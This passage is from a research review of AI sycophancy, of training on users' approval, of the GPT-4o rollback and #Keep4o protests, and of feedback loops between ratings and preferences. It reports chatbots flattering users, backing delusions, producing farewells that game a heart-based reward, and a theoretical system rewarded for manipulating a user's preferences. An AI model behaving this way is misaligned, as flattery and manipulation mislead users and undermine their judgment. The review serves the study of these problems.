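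In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would value different kinds of support with it. They valued understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version. They rated the sycophantic one higher for understanding and validation, which people in the first study had valued more from someone close to them, but not for information.

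In the third study, 592 people had one conversation with an AI about a problem, then predicted how it would go if they took the same problem to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The d value is the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. With a d of 0.18, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group about 55% of the time.

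In the three-week study, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, in which the user was considering or had done something unwise. Each week they rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their AI and from people close to them. They remained more inclined to ask close friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19).

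This difference appeared early and lasted for all three weeks. If people had gradually learned to want affirmation, the difference should have grown. They may instead have liked the sycophantic version from the start. The only rating of the conversations that rose with use was how well people felt the AI understood them.

The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 vs. 5.70 out of 7). This comparison can't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral AI raised it, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. They found no significant effect on three of their four main outcomes: how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and whether they rated themselves above the average person. The sycophantic group also didn't spend less time with other people.

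### How much affirmation people choose

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled versions and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

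Training a model on these choices would make it more sycophantic. But the options didn't include ordinary GPT-4o, and the neutral version lacked even the affirming phrases a chatbot would normally use. The result therefore shows that people prefer a lot of affirmation to almost none, but not that they would choose more than they already get.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made that comparison in an experiment with 1,500 people. Some participants discussed decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, with an ordinary chatbot, which already tended to raise arguments for whatever the user was leaning towards. Others used one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, in a choice with real consequences, though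 the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users like. People may want more of it when discussing a broken friendship than an investment, which could also explain why the two studies disagree.

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led *PRISM-X*, also led an earlier experiment that found a similar limit to the appeal of warmth and tracked how that appeal changed. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked with a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers set the model's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to its internal calculations to make it friendlier or subtracted to make it more formal. Participants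 found moderately warm versions most appealing.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Adaptation-level theory would predict this if people judge warmth against what they are used to. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions throughout the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings like those developers use in training overestimate how much people will like a warm model later.

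The warm versions still made people more attached. Participants felt sadder when conversations with these versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as the conversations became less engaging. A developer who looked only at ratings of each conversation would miss this attachment.

However, each person rated only what their own model had written that day. The scores therefore can't show whether people would have rated the same answer differently at the end of the month, or whether the conversations had changed.

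### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a study with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. They also varied whether people typed or spoke, but they didn't compare more and less affirming models.

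On the first and last days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a person online or a person face to face. They could tick more than one option or say they had no preference.

| Assigned topics | Chose AI, first day | Chose AI, last day | Chose a human, first day | Chose a human, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
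| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Preference for AI rose significantly more in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal group. Only the personal group showed a significantly larger fall in preference for humans than the non-personal group. The change in whom people wanted to confide in evidently depended on what they discussed with the chatbot, not just on using it every day.

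In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, an essay on the same data, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this path dependence, meaning that a good experience of support from an AI makes people more likely to return to it and less likely to turn to humans. But participants could tick several options, so choosing AI didn't rule out choosing people. In the personal group, the final figures add up to 115.5%, so at least 15.5% of members chose both AI and people.

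The groups also differed at the start. In the personal group, 31.6% already chose AI, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. Random assignment would rarely produce so wide a gap between groups of roughly equal size. The researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. The researchers adjusted for people's first answers, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

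Two shorter experiments compared AI with human listeners. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to chat with one or the other for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

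Shi and colleagues emphasise the appeal of AI, but the human conversations seem to have contributed more to this gap. Before the chat, 67.7% of the people assigned to an AI had wanted one, and that share rose by only about two points afterwards. Among those assigned to a person, 62.2% had wanted an AI, and that share fell by about 17 points. People had feared judgment from a stranger and found much less than they expected. The comparison is rough because the first question was about the coming chat and the second was about a future experience. The human option was also always a stranger, while most people would consider a friend first.

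Talking to an AI raised people's expectations of the emotional support one could offer by about one point on a seven-point scale. Among people assigned to an AI, those who had wanted one enjoyed the conversation more than those who had wanted a person, although an AI judge found no difference in how empathetic the replies were. The researchers hadn't assigned these preferences, so people who wanted an AI may simply have been easier for an AI to please.

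### What people consider acceptable

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day study at Google DeepMind, measured the belief that people should feel free to confide in a chatbot, which is different from wanting to confide in one. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, and another's received a profile based on a survey the participant had filled in. The control group's chatbot had no personal information.

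Before and after the study, participants rated how acceptable it was for people to seek advice, care or friendship from chatbots and to share intimate information with them. Approval rose on all four questions, by 0.17 points for seeking advice and 0.74 for sharing intimate information. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't compare these increases with changes among people who didn't use one.

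Personalisation didn't add to the increase. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations ended up less approving of seeking advice and care from chatbots than the control group, by 0.22 points for advice. Those whose chatbot had a profile were less approving of seeking advice, by 0.15 points. If the groups were equally large and started at the same level, approval of seeking advice still rose in all three, by about 0.29 points in the control group, 0.07 with memory and 0.14 with a profile. The differences come from exploratory tests that the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some could be due to chance. The groups didn't differ significantly on friendship or intimate information, or in how close people felt to the chatbot.

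Beliefs about what is acceptable could last, but some other effects of a conversation fade quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 people advised strangers on three dilemmas that each set personal interests against obligations to others, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed summary written by AI models.

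After the conversations, people put more weight on personal goals such as success than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d between 0.37 and 0.51). The difference had nearly disappeared by the third dilemma, which they considered without AI. The whole session lasted about half an hour.

The chatbots gave different people very similar replies. On the same dilemma, one model's replies to two people had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, though some of that comes from the shared topic. Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in the advice that participants then wrote, although people did borrow words from their own conversation. With 50 people per group, the study could have missed a modest convergence. The result still suggests that similar chatbot replies don't necessarily make people's own advice more alike, at least within ten minutes.

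A shift that fades this fast could still affect training, because people usually rate an answer right after reading it. The model would then learn from whatever mood or priorities the conversation had produced, even if these were gone an hour later.

### How far this evidence reaches

None of these studies compared people who had used models with different preference training. Ibrahim and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with instructions designed to isolate one trait, and gave all three versions the same guidance on tone and formatting. Training on ratings, by contrast, can change many traits together, including length, vocabulary and formatting. Isolating one trait makes the results clearer evidence about affirmation, but they can't show whether people come to want a familiar style.

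Sycophantic answers can also differ from one another. An AI that agrees with everyone will tell one user to leave a job and another to stay, depending on what each wants to hear, though both answers may open warmly. A person who gets used to agreement might want more of it without caring whether the answers are conventional.

Most of the measured effects are small, but training at a low β could amplify them if they affected ratings. Nobody has shown that regular use makes raters more likely to prefer affirming answers. In the closest evidence, from Kirk and colleagues, people found warm models less engaging as they got used to them, which suggests the opposite.

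### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign people to use a narrow or a varied model for several weeks, then have both groups rate the same set of answers. Both models should come from the same fine-tuned model and give answers of similar quality and length. To test the effect of approval training, the models could differ only in whether the ratings used to train them included raters' preference for typical text. The researchers would have to check that this preference had made one model narrower.

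A third group would use no chatbot. Participants in the other two would need to make several open-ended requests a day, such as for stories, ideas or explanations, to have a chance of noticing repetition. Many people already use chatbots that went through similar training, so their expectations may have formed before the study begins. Recruiting people who rarely use chatbots would help.

Before and after those weeks, all participants would judge the same answers without knowing who or what had written them. Some answers would be conventional and others unusual, and independent readers would have matched them for quality. Participants would choose between pairs of answers, to show whether their tastes had changed, and rate single answers, to show whether they had become harder to please in general. The researchers should also ask participants which answer they expect an assistant to give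 and which they think it ought to give. Repeating the test a few weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

The study would need roughly 390 people per group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, about the size of the effects in the three-week sycophancy study. If one in six people dropped out, it would have to recruit about 470 per group.

If the people who had used the narrow model chose conventional answers more often than those who had used the varied one, repetition would have taught them to like what they were used to. If they chose such answers less often, repetition would have bored them. If they chose the same answers as the other group but correctly predicted what an assistant would say, the narrow model would have changed what they expected but not what they wanted.

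## Two products that trained on live users' approval

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but two companies have trained chatbots using clicks on reaction buttons as a reward and described what happened. Meta compared versions of one model on live users. OpenAI published no such comparison for GPT-4o, but when it later removed the model from ChatGPT, the protest that followed showed what some users had come to expect.

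### Hearts as a reward

People who use Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, and they do this for about one answer in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a model to earn more of these hearts.

The team chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. When the share of a new user's first-day answers that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. But satisfied users may both give hearts and come back, so a model that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

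The researchers took a million examples from real conversations, chosen so that a tenth had received a heart. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the answer, and whether the answer got a heart. They trained a small Llama 3 model on these examples to estimate the probability of a heart, which they call P[Love]. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in live tests.

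The team then trained a larger Llama 3 model with three rewards, each on its own set of prompts. Two came from reward models trained on paid annotators' judgments of helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). The third was P[Love], weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to produce three versions of the model. For each prompt, the model generated four answers and learned from the best-scoring one, under a KL penalty. Finally, the team randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

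| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Average helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version raised the rate of hearts by 28%, from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,280. The moderate version's gain is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

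Han and colleagues claim in their summary that hearts increased by up to 28% while helpfulness and safety were maintained, but the version with that increase also lost the most helpfulness. They report the loss as 16%, but that percentage isn't meaningful because only the difference between two reward scores matters. The difference was 0.25 points, which under Bradley and Terry's formula means raters would pick the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. That is a modest but real loss of helpfulness in exchange for a few hundred extra hearts per million answers.

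### Why goodbyes scored well

The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so the researchers thought it useful mainly for improving tone and style.

The models also began to say goodbye too often. In one example, the baseline answered a greeting by asking how the user was and offering to help, but the higher-scoring answer said that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said "bye" turn after turn. Both versions that learned from hearts ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did.

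In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get a heart, because people often give one as they leave a conversation that went well. The heart may have been for the whole conversation, but the reward model could only attach it to the last answer. The reward model therefore learned to score farewells highly, and the chatbot learned to produce them even when nobody was leaving.

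Comparisons between two answers to the same message largely avoid this problem, because both answers follow the same conversation. Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model could be trained without such pairs. They took a public set of paired choices, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it as good or bad. Accuracy fell by only 3%. But each label still recorded whether the answer had beaten an alternative in the same conversation. Hearts don't record this, so the test leaves out the main reason they mislead.

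Meta's test is good evidence that a reward based on users' reactions can change a chatbot's manner, because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. The reward may also have made answers to different prompts more alike, since a greeting and a line of gibberish could now get the same farewell. However, the researchers didn't measure variety, and even the aggressive version said "bye" in fewer than 3% of its answers. They also didn't ask what users expected. Users may have enjoyed the warmth at first and tired of it later, as participants did in Kirk and colleagues' month-long study.

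Han and colleagues suggest rewarding the model for hearts only when its answer also scores well for helpfulness. That should allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but not when the user has just arrived.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon reported that the model had become absurdly flattering. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April. It began restoring an earlier version on 28 April, which took about a day.

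In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

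In an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that these changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

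Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, and the thumbs reward scores it two points above. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.7 points lower overall. If that share falls to 60%, it scores 0.2 points higher. At a β of 0.1, the second mix would multiply the odds of flattery by about seven, even though neither reward's scores had changed. Shapira and colleagues' condition for amplification describes this kind of reversal. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

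Meta's results make the account more believable because there, too, more weight on users' reactions went with a lower score on the reward from trained annotators. But Meta changed only that weight, whereas OpenAI changed several things at once. Without a version of the April update that left out the thumbs reward, outsiders can't tell whether that reward was the main cause, a minor one, or harmful only in combination with the other changes.

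Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI the updated model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone than sycophancy. The company had no launch test for sycophancy. Its other automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in live A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

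The public disliked the April update more than its test ratings had suggested. Perhaps people enjoy a single compliment but find it worthless once they see ChatGPT praise everyone's ideas. The people who complained may also have differed from the people in the tests. In either case, the complaints suggest that many users thought an assistant shouldn't flatter them. If getting approval from an assistant had taught people to expect ever more of it, they should have liked the update more.

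### Removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users at the same time. People protested on social media, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

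Users were asking for the return of a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI considered more balanced than the April update, which the company had withdrawn more than three months earlier. Critics still found GPT-4o too agreeable.

People who chose the restored model didn't always get answers from it. In September, Wu recounts, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever the user had selected. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, having announced the decision on 29 January.

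OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day by the time of the announcement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, Fortune) puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Free users had lost access to GPT-4o in August, so if OpenAI's figure counted everyone who used ChatGPT, the share was higher among people who could choose the model. Some people who liked GPT-4o may also have stayed with ChatGPT's default model. Even so, most users didn't miss GPT-4o's manner enough to keep choosing it.

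### What the protesters wrote

Several researchers studied the protest through public posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published on X with the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two coders read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and some users grieved for it by a name they had given it. About 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's ten codes.

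Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model used the language of rights and consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Posts that mentioned this loss also used the language of grief and betrayal more often (19.3% compared with 13.4%), but that difference could have been due to chance. Lai concludes that losing the choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights in particular.

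The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The study doesn't clearly show that lost choice mattered more for one kind of protest than for the other, because the uncertainty ranges for the two comparisons overlap heavily. Someone who writes about choice is also likely to write about consent, whatever made them angry. The most striking figure, that 52% of posts with words such as "forced" also invoked rights, comes from only 31 posts.

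The first reactions also differed by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found that 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones expressed attachment. The English posts contained more insults, jokes and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. But the posts came mostly from X and from people who chose to comment, so different kinds of users may have posted in each language.

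Wu studied a much larger set, 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories Wu had written. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to how OpenAI had treated it, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
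| GPT-4o's style of interaction and quality of response | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

The relationship and the style may be hard to separate, since 42% of posts that mentioned style also mentioned trust or the relationship. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts. For the six reasons in the table, agreement beyond chance between a human coder and the majority of five AI models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages are therefore approximate, but they suggest no single reason dominated.

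Posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026, not after the removal in August 2025. OpenAI had given about two weeks' notice of the retirement and almost none of the removal, so surprise can't explain all of the anger. The movement may have been louder the second time because it had six months to organise. The notice also didn't give anyone a way to keep the model in ChatGPT.

### The same release on Reddit

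People who post under #Keep4o have already taken a side. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers a broader group. The researchers collected 668,063 posts published between October 2022 and December 2025 on 20 Reddit forums about AI models. They used a language model to label each post's attitude towards the model it mentioned, then compared the weeks before and after each release.

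After the GPT-5 launch, the share of positive posts about OpenAI's models fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative ones rose by 10.3. This was the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the study. Complaints about removed features and forced upgrades increased, but so did complaints about declining performance and inconsistent behavior. Some people said the change had broken their writing or coding routines.

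People don't always resent a new version of a model. When Anthropic released Claude 4, negative posts about its models fell by 10.5 points. When DeepSeek released R1, negative posts rose by 16 points, mostly because heavy demand caused errors and downtime. Lost access can therefore cause a surge of anger even when a model's familiar manner hasn't changed.

GPT-4o itself disappointed people when it came out in May 2024. Complaints about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 points, the largest rise of any theme in the study, because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that users couldn't yet try. The people who mourned GPT-4o's manner fifteen months later had learned to expect it from using the model rather than from a demonstration.

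Complaints eased after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which Rahimzadeh and colleagues call a partial recovery. GPT-5.1's friendlier manner may have helped, but by then paying users had also regained GPT-4o, and others had had time to get used to GPT-5. Reddit's AI forums attract technically minded people, so the study can't show how ChatGPT users in general felt.

### Whether newer models lost their empathy

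Many protesters said the newer models were cold. In March 2026, Keeman and Keeman tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each script five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, then had an AI judge score all 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 on six measures.

The average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.115). But GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 vs. 8.41) and worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 vs. 9.70). In one script, a 17-year-old hints at self-harm. GPT-5-mini's score for recognising the crisis never fell below 7.8, but GPT-4o's fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, which suggests that a model can seem caring and still miss a sign of danger.

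Keeman and Keeman's test doesn't justify their firm conclusion that empathy did not change and that users had misdiagnosed what they lost. A nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that the models were equal, and with averages close to 9, the scale left little room to show that one was warmer. The researchers also instructed every model to "be warm", which would tend to hide differences in default warmth. The judge was part of a product that the first author's company sells, and the researchers have not yet checked its scores against human experts' scores.

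The study may also not have tested the models that people were comparing. The protesters had mostly moved from GPT-4o in ChatGPT to the full GPT-5 or its successors, but the study used the smaller GPT-5-mini. It accessed all three models through OpenAI's service for developers. Wu notes that the newest dated version of GPT-4o there was from November 2024, while ChatGPT had used later versions.

Because GPT-4o's scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered it for occasional moments of unusual understanding. But its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either. They argue that o4-mini didn't attract similar devotion because few people used it for ordinary conversation. This is possible, but they didn't ask any users what they remembered.

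A simpler explanation is that people missed a style they were used to. Two answers that show the same understanding of someone's grief might get the same empathy score, but a user who had known one tone for a year would immediately notice a new one.

### Expecting something of the model or of the company

The protest fits part of this account of expectations. People had learned how GPT-4o would respond, many thought ChatGPT should keep responding that way, and they complained when it stopped. This looks like a norm within the group. But the group was small compared with ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and its members posted often, about ten times per account in Wu's data. Other users' complaints about flattery that April show that they wanted less of the warmth this group valued.

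Much of the anger was also about the company. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% that asked for access to GPT-4o. A person could make the first demand without caring how a chatbot talks. Anyone who had built a working routine around a tool might be angry to lose it, even if it had been curt.

Users could still select GPT-4o when OpenAI began switching models during conversations, so their objections help to separate concern about its manner from concern about losing access to it. In about 5,700 posts, users objected to switching, new safety restrictions or other changes in the model's behaviour. They mentioned GPT-4o's style or the quality of its responses in 30% of these posts, and said there was no equivalent replacement in 39%. This suggests that some users cared about the manner itself.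 But OpenAI had switched models without asking them, so they had also lost control over which model answered.

The case also fits poorly with the idea that people had come to want what all chatbots have in common, because protesters valued GPT-4o for seeming unlike other models, including its successor. If approval training had made every chatbot sound the same, they would have had little to miss. Nobody compared the protesters with people who had used a version of GPT-4o without the same preference training, so we can't tell whether that training caused their attachment. Memory, personal history and fifteen months of habit could also have caused it.

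OpenAI says that feedback from the protesting users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It lists improvements to personality and creative work, and settings that let people choose a friendlier tone or adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. It doesn't say whether the feedback became a training reward or only guided product decisions. The settings gave each user more choice over the model's manner, whereas a reward built from the protesters' ratings could have made the model warmer for everyone.

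## Whether ratings, outputs and expectations reinforce one another

OpenAI's use of feedback from GPT-4o's defenders shows how one model's answers can influence its successors. According to the fourth premise, ratings continually have this effect because the answers people read change their preferences, which then change later models' answers.

Ratings, outputs and expectations reinforce one another only if reading a model's answers changes which answers people pick. Rising standards, such as those on Chatbot Arena, aren't enough, because voters who are harder to please may still prefer the same answer.

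### Training that rewards changing people

Most training methods treat people's preferences as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what can go wrong when an AI system can change those preferences. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts step by step. Each action moves the world to a new state, and a fixed formula assigns a reward. They add the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. Each state of mind has its own reward formula, so a person may score the same action differently after their state of mind changes.

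In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Over three steps his scores total +100, which is more than if the system left him alone, so a system trained to maximise the sum would convert him. The original Bob would never want to see conspiracy theories and the converted Bob always would, and the mathematics doesn't determine which of them is right.

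Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person whose preferences can change once, permanently. If the changed person gives higher scores on average than the unchanged one ever would, then changing them is the best policy over a long enough period. Suppose a user who has come to like conventional answers approves of 80% of a chatbot's answers, while one who hasn't approves of 70%. If the chatbot loses five approvals while winning the user over, the higher approval rate makes up for them after 50 more answers.

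Training that scores each answer separately wouldn't count those later approvals. But it can still reward harmful influence that works immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets the next click even if it makes people trust the site less.

The researchers then compare eight ways to decide whose preferences a system should serve.

| Rule | Whose judgment counts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores later |
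| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every objection the person had before the change |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or satisfy them in ways the person comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward unwanted influence |
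| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Allows quick forms of influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the AI | Often permits only doing nothing |

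Each of the rules either allows influence that people may not want or forbids too much. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the final-reward rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery or air of authority has already affected them. Collecting new ratings may not correct the problem, since Bob, once converted, would ask for more conspiracy theories.

These examples are deliberately simple, and the paper contains no data on how easily a chatbot changes people's preferences. The examples show that training can reward changing preferences, but the loop in the fourth premise doesn't require such a reward. If people come to prefer a model's style by accident, their new ratings will still train the next model toward that style.

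### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study the full feedback loop between people and AI models. They suggest that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them with apparent authority, and then learn them again from people who have become more confident in them.

In one mathematical model, an AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and gives the AI the resulting estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it includes what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice and report back with more confidence, which the AI passes on to everyone.

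The outcome depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. If N is the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's, the group locks in a false value when

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, two weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Below it, the group settles on the truth.

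Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but that depends on how much weight the AI gives a crowd. If it gave 100 people together only as much weight as one trusted source, λ₁ would be 0.01, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves to meet the condition. The researchers acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows. The model is also about beliefs that can be false, unlike a liking for tidy endings. For matters of taste, its useful idea is the threshold beyond which two influences reinforce each other.

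The researchers then ran simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to everyone's opinions. On all four topics, they converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the feedback loop can produce agreement without any new evidence. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority. One model also wrote everyone's opinions, so its tendencies may have contributed to the convergence.

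Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in about 838,000 conversations from WildChat, the same collection the Artificial Hivemind study took its requests from. They measured the variety of ideas in what users wrote about morality, politics and religion. If newer versions of GPT had learned from people influenced by older versions, variety should start to fall faster whenever the site switched to a new version.

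The trend in variety turned downwards at all three version changes that could be tested. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, version changes were associated with lower variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

A new version can also attract different users or lead people to try different tasks, which could change the ideas in their messages. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and call their evidence preliminary. They also didn't study ratings. Their results are a reason to look for a loop in what people believe, but they don't show that such a loop makes answers more conventional.

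### How strong the effect on raters would have to be

A small model with invented numbers can show when such a loop would grow. Let x be the share of a chatbot's answers that are conventional, and p the share of raters who prefer a conventional answer to an unusual one of equal quality. Suppose that

p = 0.5 + k(x − 0.5)

The number k measures how strongly people's choices follow what they have been reading. If k is 0.2, raters who see only conventional answers prefer them 60% of the time, and raters who see an even mix have no preference.

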